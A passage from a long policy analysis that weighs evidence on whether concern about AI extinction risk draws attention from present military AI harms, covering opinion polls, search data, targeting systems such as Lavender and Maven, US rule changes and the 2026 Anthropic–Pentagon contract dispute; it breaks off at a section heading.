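The result is harder to apply to military uses of AI, which the article does not mention. The present harms it names as people's main worries are ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. Extending the result to targeting software assumes that people treat it like these other harms, and they may not. A story about machines that kill everyone might make readers more wary of a drone that picks its own targets, or it might make a drone with a human operator seem less dangerous by comparison.

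The experiments also measured ratings given soon after a single reading. According to the Noema essay, attention shifts because people watch what others attend to, and somebody alone at a screen gets none of those cues. Rating scales also let a participant call every harm serious, whereas rankings force a choice. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in the first two experiments, and in May they asked about support for AI regulation, the outcome closest to the question of military limits, but their article's main results cover neither.

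The experiments also did not include officials, editors or company staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals, but regards agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

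The June experiment partly replicated the earlier two, but the same team ran it. In the closest related work since then, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on different themes with 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk performed worst, while jobs and children performed best. They did not measure whether one theme displaced another, but a message that moves few people is unlikely to cause a large shift in public concern. Both studies may be out of date on this point, since Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

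### Does worry run out?

Researchers had the same argument about climate change. Under the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat means worrying less about others. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, before and during the coronavirus pandemic. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus.

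*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed. Other studies found that climate worry, online climate discussion and attention to climate news declined during the pandemic, and that climate worry declines during wars. In those cases the near danger drew concern away from the distant one, while critics of extinction talk fear the reverse.

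Two dangers from AI are also more alike than a virus and a warming planet. Reading about one AI danger may remind people of another, which would make displacement less likely than in the climate studies. But a parliament or a newspaper may set aside one slot for "AI", and then two AI dangers would compete for attention more directly than a virus and the climate do.

Worry tends to go with support for public action. *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of attitudes to the pandemic and climate change, found that people who perceived a greater threat from either one were more willing to have the government spend money on research to reduce it. This held after the researchers controlled for politics and demographics. The evidence on whether it also holds for military uses of AI is less reassuring.

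### Polls on weapons and surveillance

Pollsters asked Americans about military AI several times in February and March 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) presents a one-day survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Morning Consult also conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with a position in the dispute. The group disclosed with the results that its vice-president of policy signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers registered voters.

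These three surveys took place online. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) has the best method of the group, because interviewers telephoned a random sample. Its questions were also the most neutral.

| Poll | Sample and dates (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 1,976 adults, 25 February | Concern about "AI-controlled weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement" | 54% very concerned |
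| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2,200 adults, 6–8 March | Should military policy require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system kills a target? | 73% yes, about one in eight no |
| | | Should the government be able to use AI to track citizens' communications and movements continuously? | 24% yes, 62% no |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, 8–12 March | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military decides |
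| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March | "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| | | The same, for "surveillance for security purposes" | 45% support, 44% oppose |

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Americans reject continuous tracking of citizens by a wide margin but split evenly on military surveillance "for security purposes", a phrase that doesn't specify who is being watched. "Select military targets" could also mean different things. It could describe software like Lavender, which puts names on a list for an officer, or a drone that attacks whatever it chooses, and the Pentagon's rules treat those very differently.

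The same people can give answers that seem inconsistent. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 29% agreed that AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide alone to kill, although only about one in eight opposed a rule requiring human approval. Perhaps the word "ever" made respondents imagine exceptions. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026) described Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's retaliation before asking for opinions on AI in war, which may have influenced the answers.

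A figure like 73% overstates how firm opinion is. In Morning Consult's February survey, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, but another 49% wanted it to research them without deployment. Gallup found in 2025 that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and described support for them as conditional.

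Morning Consult's survey is also relevant to whether the Zurich result extends to military uses of AI. Some 56% of respondents were very concerned about AI-driven misinformation, 54% about weapons that fire without human involvement and 53% about mass surveillance of Americans by the government. If people feel much the same about autonomous weapons as about misinformation, extinction headlines may have as little effect on concern about the weapons as on concern about misinformation. However, the figures for all six scenarios fell between 53% and 56%, so some respondents may have called everything very concerning.

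People do not always act on what they call a concern. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. When Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the most common fear was job loss, at 64%. A legislator who follows voters' priorities would have little reason to spend time on extinction or targeting software, and more reason to spend it on jobs.

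### Do people who fear AI want military limits?

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), the best survey on the question, found that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI. It draws on an Ipsos poll of 9,000 people in nine countries, taken in January 2026. The prediction made before data collection was that these people would be less supportive. Those who think that concern about future AI harms and concern about present military uses support each other would also expect people who fear AI most to want the tightest limits on armies.

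One study measured support for military AI with an index of six uses, from decision support without lethal force to fully autonomous killing. The researchers suggest that some people worry about AI because they think it is powerful, and want their own side to have it for the same reason. Other research has linked fear of rival states to support for autonomous weapons. Opposition to lethal autonomy did not predict views of military AI in general, only of the fully autonomous lethal use. So a person can oppose fully autonomous weapons and still accept software that analyses intelligence or helps officers choose among options.

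This result weakens the hope, shared by Kritski and Almeida, that fear of AI will build support for arms control. It also complicates the distraction argument, because it suggests that fear could loosen restrictions without distracting anyone, if frightened people want a stronger army. However, the survey asked about AI risk in general, not extinction, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether worry about AI causes support for military AI. Another attitude, such as a belief that the world is dangerous, could produce both.

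Quinnipiac's March poll of Americans provides mixed evidence for the complements argument. The differences between parties appear to fit it. Among Democrats, 49% were very concerned about AI and 72% opposed its use to select targets, compared with 28% and 27% of Republicans. The differences between age groups do not. Members of Generation Z were no more likely than baby boomers to be very concerned about AI (35% against 39%), but far more of them opposed AI target selection (69% against 40%). Views of the military, or of the administration that runs it, may explain more than worry about AI does. Quinnipiac broke its answers on targeting down by party, sex, education, age and income, but not by how concerned each respondent was about AI, which would be a more direct test.

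Public worry about AI has since focused more on control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. "Human control" could mean controlling a superintelligent system or having a person decide when a weapon fires. A politician could satisfy the same voters with a law on frontier models or a rule about drones, and voters who feel they already have one may press less for the other.

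### Searches, laws and grants

Unlike surveys, counts of searches and grants record what people do rather than what they say. The most detailed count dates from late 2023. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the extinction-risk camp than to its critics, examined legislation, Google searches, social-media followings and grants for signs that the extinction warnings of that spring had harmed work on present dangers.

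For the searches, the author fitted a simple model to Google data from January 2022 onwards. In the model, interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias depends on interest in extinction risk, interest in AI generally, and unmeasured influences. Allowing for general interest matters because ChatGPT increased searches for everything to do with AI. The model gives a true causal effect only if the unmeasured influences are independent of one another, and the author concedes that they probably are not.

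The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary. The middle column gives the estimated effect when interest in extinction risk rises by one standard deviation. The last column compares the months after the warnings with the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings.

| Search topic | Effect of interest in extinction risk (95% interval) | Change after spring 2023 |
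|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |

Autonomous weapons were the only military topic in the analysis, and the only one of these four where searches fell. The estimated effect of extinction risk on these searches is slightly positive and could easily be zero, so the model gives no evidence that it caused the fall. Searches may also have been unusually high in the earlier period because the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The analysis still supports the general conclusion that interest in present harms held up, but the military exception is easy to miss. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" also probably exclude people looking for news about software that ranks suspects.

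The search data and the Zurich experiments give different results for some other harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no reliable drop in concern about present harms, while the model shows small negative effects of extinction risk on searches for copyright and AI ethics. Both results can be right, since people may look up a problem less often but care about it as much as before. Copyright is a poor test, though, because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

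American policymakers did not obviously neglect present civilian harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as frontier models, and members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. The author lists no bills on the armed forces and did not count defence legislation separately. The British government's summit at Bletchley Park that November was a partial exception to this attention to present harms. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the organisers said that other forums were better suited to present harms.

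Grants to groups that work on present harms grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to approve grants, so some of this money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Neither the League nor the Institute works mainly on military AI, so Founders Pledge's complaint that the field lacks funding could be true even as these grants grow.

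Follower counts on Twitter, now X, are the closest thing to a measure of attention for a critic of military AI. Meredith Whittaker, who wrote "Mind the Gap" with Khlaaf and Myers West, gained followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, as did Emily Bender. But Whittaker is known for several causes, including privacy, so her follower count doesn't show how many people followed her for her work on military AI.

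*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument: that politicians focus on the future, that talk of extinction caused this focus, and that the focus draws effort away from present harms. It concludes that the argument is "largely unsupported" because attention to immediate problems has not declined and has sometimes grown. This is a sound answer to a claim about present harms as a whole, but a weaker answer to a claim about military targeting, because attention to targeting could fall while attention to deepfakes and job losses rose.

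### Research papers and news

Other evidence concerns who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (unrelated to the paper by Khlaaf and colleagues), studied the divide between AI safety, which they associate with control and existential risk, and AI ethics, which they associate with fairness and present harm. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442.

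Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Terms from both lists appeared in 9.5% of the papers. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

The divide is real but less stark than that suggests. By the same classification, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Two ethics authors were less likely to be connected within five steps (15.0%) than an ethics author and a safety author, and by seven steps the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that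 concentration would appear however the network was divided.

The insularity of safety and ethics researchers does not show that one field took anything from the other. The number of papers is nearly equal, with 2,874 purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, though much of that balance comes from two conferences devoted to ethics and society. The two groups might draw on separate resources, as the Future of Life Institute argued, or they might apply to the same funders without working together. Co-authorship data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

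This study barely covers military work. Its safety terms include "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race", and its ethics terms include "facial recognition" and "meaningful human control", but the researchers did not report results for any of them. Their list of application areas includes health care, criminal justice, employment and education, but not defence. They also instructed the language model to exclude papers that merely apply AI to another field, so a paper on improving tank detection with AI would not have counted.

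News coverage is harder still to assess. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarming coverage of AI often follows existential themes, but that finding concerns tone and does not show that reports on military AI disappeared. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) write that earlier research on AI narratives lacked an in-depth understanding of those about weapons. A useful count would track monthly articles on military AI, separate targeting software from killer robots, and allow for wars, which generate such articles whatever else is in the news.

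Discussion has also shifted among the people who talk most about extinction. Researchers used a text classifier to track discussion in one online community devoted to AI risk, and found that after ChatGPT's release it moved towards the misuse of existing systems, for example to make malware or bombs. These concerns are closer to the present, but they still centre on "bad actors", a focus that critics of AI safety object to.

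One survey suggests that experts also still worry about weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to pick the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8%, ahead of the centralisation of power with 23.5% and dangerous capabilities in AI systems with 21.6%. Because the top category combines weapons with cyberattacks, the result does not show how many specialists were thinking of armies and how many of terrorists using chatbots.

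## How present military uses are regulated and what loosened the rules

Military AI is lightly regulated in some ways, as critics who blame talk of future risk tend to assume. Armies work under a large body of law, most of it older than the software it now applies to. But little of that law deals with programs that recommend targets, and military and intelligence officials do most of the enforcing themselves.

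### The law of war and the review of weapons

The law of armed conflict covers every strike, whatever software is used to plan it. Commanders may attack only military targets, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must do everything feasible to verify their targets. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expands the Geneva Conventions, also requires armies to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, though both accept many of its rules as customary law.

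Article 36 of the protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has run its own legal reviews since the 1970s. Ranking suspects by algorithm is arguably a method of warfare, so a lawyer could apply Article 36 to targeting software. But each state decides for itself what to review, and few publish the results. A review also assesses a weapon only as it exists at the time. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as common knowledge from Ukraine that battlefield technology changes faster than armies can keep up with.

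For autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds a senior review to the legal one. The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", that it accounts for risks to bystanders, and that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its operator intended or else stop or request new instructions. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers then look for evidence that the weapon has been tested realistically, that operators can understand it and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon needs another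 review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles do not need the senior review if they fire only at objects such as missiles and drones. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. Its definition of fielding excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments", so a unit can try out an autonomous weapon before the second review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the whole process for "urgent military need".

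The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment over the use of force does not necessarily require manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides when, where and why to launch an autonomous weapon may be exercising enough judgment.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how strict the review is. In 2019 the department said that no weapon had yet needed one. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no programme had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that an official at a January 2023 briefing declined to tell civil-society groups whether that had changed. DefenseScoop (2023) found that by that October officials seemed, as a general practice, not to discuss which systems go through review. The complaint that the directive holds the United States back is hard to believe, because no weapon was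 formally reviewed in its first seven years. The directive could have delayed weapons in that period only by discouraging people from proposing them, which is possible but would be hard to detect.

Congress has since demanded more information through the defence authorization acts for 2024, 2025 and 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. Legislators added these duties when interest in frontier AI was high, which counts against the attention claim, at least for autonomous weapons. But they require only reporting, and they do not cover software that just makes recommendations.

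### What intelligence agencies may collect

American law regulates surveillance mostly at the point of collection. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the National Security Agency (NSA) target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the agency also collects their messages with Americans. A special court approves the programme's procedures but does not choose or check the targets, who numbered almost 350,000 in 2025. The FBI has searched databases containing this material millions of times for information about Americans, and the court called its violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread". Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the programme continued under approvals the court had already given.

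Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, is looser. It lets agencies collect data abroad in bulk without naming a target or getting a judge's approval. Under its SOMALGET programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

Agencies must then follow rules that protect Americans whose messages they have collected. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, an essay from the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter surveillance law, explains how language models undermine them:

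- **Deletion.** Agencies delete most information about Americans after five years unless an official finds an intelligence reason to keep it. A model can draft such reasons faster than any official can read them.
- **Masking.** Reports replace an American's name with a label, and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. A model may work out who the person is from context and leave no record.
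- **Searches.** Limits apply when an analyst types in an American's name or email address. If an analyst asks a model who is organising a protest, the answer may include a person whose name nobody typed.

The essay's argument about how the rules work is persuasive, but it describes what models could do and cites no case of an agency using one this way. Any analysis of AI by the surveillance court remains classified.

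Agencies can also buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant before the government could compel a phone company to hand over a week of location records, and in June 2026 it extended that reasoning to shorter periods. The government maintains that neither ruling applies to purchases. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, which draws on press investigations, US Special Operations Command bought location data harvested from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the armed forces reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. A 2024 policy calls for more care with sensitive purchased data, but each agency decides what is sensitive. The House passed a bill in 2024 to ban many such purchases, but the Senate did not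 take it up.

These records matter for targeting as well as privacy. "We kill people based on metadata," said Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA.

Surveillance law has long had gaps. Executive Order 12333 predates the first compute threshold by more than forty years, and Congress passed Section 702 in 2008. Concern about frontier models could at most have kept legislators from closing these gaps. The Biden administration tried to narrow some of them with the limits on AI in its 2024 framework.

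### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the best-documented case of software that recommends targets. Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 in one day during the 2021 war. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

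Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, largely to confirm that the target was a man. Commanders accepted an error rate of about 10%, estimated from a check of several hundred names. The six officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

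At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in only about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 people on the list had no real link to a militant group. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so these figures don't measure deaths.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts may describe the same program, since a database that combines phone records, contacts and addresses can rank people without anyone calling the result a prediction. But they contradict each other on whether analysts examined each target independently. In December 2024, the New York Times separately supported the claims about civilian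 deaths, reporting an order, issued on the day of the Hamas attack, that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack and said it had continued to obey the law.

The applicable rule required the army to do everything feasible to verify targets, but no treaty sets a minimum review time or a maximum error rate. A commander can argue that the pace of the war allowed only 20 seconds, and a critic can answer that the army chose that pace. Only a court or a military investigation could settle the dispute for a particular strike, and it would need records that the army controls. The Pentagon's directive would not have helped even if it had bound Israel, because Lavender does not fire weapons.

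Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thinks this shows that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial. She argues that a model too unreliable to choose targets alone is also too unreliable to recommend them to an officer who tends to agree with it. This doesn't hold in general, because a careful reviewer with independent evidence can catch mistakes that an autonomous weapon would act on. It is much more plausible when the reviewer has only 20 seconds. Her evidence on reliability is about generative models, which she says are often only 50% accurate, and Lavender is not a generative model.

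### Maven from Iraq to Iran

The American counterpart is Maven, the project that Google employees protested against in 2018. It has since grown into a platform, built by Palantir, that combines satellite images, intercepts and other feeds on one screen. In February 2024 a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Officers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven heavily, reported that people correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. One officer could approve 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it. Military sources are rarely this frank, but the figures come from exercises and an early version of the system.

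An officer handling 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each. Researchers at Georgetown University reported that a Maven team of about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cutting the staff that much removes most of the people who used to look at each target.

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale against Iran in 2026. Its forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February. Planners had certainly prepared many of those targets beforehand. The Washington Post reported that Maven, working with Anthropic's Claude model, proposed hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision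 to shoot.

On the first day a missile hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US inquiry had traced the strike to old data that still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. If that is right, an ordinary database error led to the deaths, and AI may have had no part in it. The error still bears on the case against fast targeting, because a planner with an hour per target is more likely to notice a playground than one with less time. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI.

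Three sets of rules might have applied to Maven in Iran. The law of war required officers to verify each target but, as in Gaza, did not specify how. Directive 3000.09 did not require a senior review, because an officer approved each strike and the missile flew to the point it was given. The 2024 framework on AI in national security, which was still in force, came closest to restricting Maven's use, but it was stricter about estimating civilian casualties than about finding and ranking targets.

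### Automated guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, some attack drones steer themselves to the target after a person has chosen it. Both sides jam the radio links that small attack drones depend on, and many drones lose contact in the last few hundred metres. With automated final guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the drone follows it without a signal. Kateryna Bondar, of CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her sources included Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who had reason to advertise it. Only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had this guidance. In 2025 the Pentagon paid Auterion to send 33,000 guidance kits.

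Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires them to review these drones. Under the American definitions, the drones are semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. If a software update let a drone look for another vehicle after losing the first, it would become autonomous, and an American unit would have to seek approval before fielding it. Article 36 does not specify how much a weapon must change before a state has to review it again.

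Human control has not kept drones within the law in Ukraine either. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had hunted civilians, and that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity. The operators watched their victims on video as they attacked. The law was clear in that case but was not enforced, so better rules on autonomy would address only part of the harm.

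### What reporting on secret systems cannot establish

Leaks can reveal that a system exists and how some of its users felt about it, but they are much less useful for measuring it. The six officers who spoke to Abraham gave consistent accounts, but people who speak to journalists are more likely to be troubled by what they saw, and nobody outside the Israeli military has tested Lavender. Official statements have the opposite bias and are often carefully worded.

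Error figures for military AI usually lack a comparison. Lavender's 10% error rate may be damning, but no one has published the error rate of Israeli analysts working without it. Outsiders also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the order permitting more civilian deaths. An army with the same order and no AI would still have killed many civilians, but probably more slowly, because it would have run out of targets sooner.

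Reporting on secret systems also cannot show what officials would have done if they had worried less about frontier models. Such a worry does not appear in any leak from Gaza or Iran as a reason for leaving targeting software alone. Its absence is weak evidence against a distraction effect, since people are unlikely to write down that they were distracted.

### What loosened American rules

The loosening in Washington happened more openly, and officials usually explained it.

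| Date | Change | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force | Lawyers should not be "roadblocks" to the president's orders |
| Early 2025 | The Pentagon began dismantling its offices for reducing civilian harm | Little beyond Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality" |
| May 2025 | Hegseth cut the staff of the weapons-testing office by about half, from 94 | Duplicated work, and savings of some $300 million a year |
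| January 2026 | Hegseth required AI suppliers to accept any lawful use | Speed and American dominance in AI |
| June 2026 | President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 | Competitors' progress and earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" |
| September 2026 | Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare | Faster adoption of cheap drones |

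The cuts to civilian-harm and testing staff matter more for targeting software than the changes in written policy. Lloyd Austin, the previous defense secretary, expanded the civilian-harm work in 2022, after a mistaken drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Its specialists were meant to help commanders understand the civilian life around a target. That kind of knowledge was missing at Minab, though nobody can show that the specialists would have caught that entry. The testing office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its proposed budget for the coming year is down by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. Meanwhile, Senate plans to write the directive's review into law would give the office more to do.

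None of the official reasons for loosening the rules is that the government must concentrate on catastrophic risk. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 did weigh concerns about alignment, which means getting a model to do what its makers intend, but set them aside. It declared that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That fits the view of the officials who think both concerns have produced too many restrictions. It is the opposite of the attention claim, on which officials would have neglected targeting because they were busy with alignment.

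The June memorandum also uses vocabulary from AI safety. The White House requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Researchers who fear losing control of AI would want the same properties. In the memorandum, these properties serve the chain of command, and the same paragraph orders agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable a system or prevent its use. A critic could cite this as minor evidence for the cover claim, since language developed for future risks now makes a policy of rapid adoption sound careful. But the policy would read much the same without that language.

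Readers differ on how much the memorandum loosened the rules. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes it as putting speed ahead of governance, reversing the earlier priority. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. But the memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, orders common methods for testing AI and gave officials 90 days to write a replacement for the 2024 rules. It also added a classified annex, so part of the policy is not open to public criticism.

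The change of government explains the pattern well. The Trump administration relaxed restraints that had nothing to do with AI. In February 2025, CBS News reported that the administration had given commanders more freedom over whom to strike outside war zones. President Biden's officials talked most about the dangers of future AI, but they also expanded the civilian-harm offices, which is hard to explain if fear of future AI was crowding out concern for civilians.

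Rivalry with China is a harder case because it also involves claims about future capabilities. The memorandum does not name China, but it refers to competitors who build autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, and it includes a promise of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". Anyone who believes that the next few years of AI will decide the balance of power has a reason to cut testing now. Khlaaf and Myers West treat this belief and fear of catastrophe as parts of one framing. The American record supports the part about rivalry, which officials cite constantly, but provides almost no support for the part about catastrophe.

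Cost is the newest reason for loosening the rules. The Pentagon plans to have its Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission as delivering combat power "while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The officials in charge noted that the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation they want.

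Opponents of the loosening have not relied on distant dangers either. In June Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026) put the danger to American troops and allies first, and asked how the Pentagon would protect them if the rewrite sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that he considered the timetable "compressed". The deadline was 3 September. The law requires the secretary to explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days, so a written statement of reasons should accompany the new directive. That statement would be better evidence of motive than speeches, but Congress does not have to publish it.

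## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth's order that AI suppliers accept any lawful use led to an open dispute within two months. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier through which someone might spy on or sabotage defence systems. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that the government had previously used this power against vendors tied to adversaries, such as China's Huawei, but never against an American company.

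Anthropic is the AI company best known for worrying about what future AI might do, and its dispute with the Pentagon was about present military use. The dispute is therefore a good test of whether concern about future harms gets in the way of concern about present ones. The lawsuits also made emails and internal memoranda public, and no comparable record exists for the company policy changes of 2024 and 2025.

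### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through partner companies such as Palantir. In July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and also made awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

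According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary businesses. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

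Both bans relied on the government's promise to follow them. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. Once the Pentagon had installed a model on a classified system, the company could not change the model or switch it off. If an agency had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak or because a partner mentioned it.

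In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two bans.

The two bans mattered because they covered uses that can be lawful. The government claims the right to buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant, so an agency could lawfully have a model turn them into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would prohibit this use, which any-lawful-use terms would allow. Autonomous weapons are also lawful if they can be used within the law of war. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 is only Pentagon policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite.

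### The raid in Venezuela

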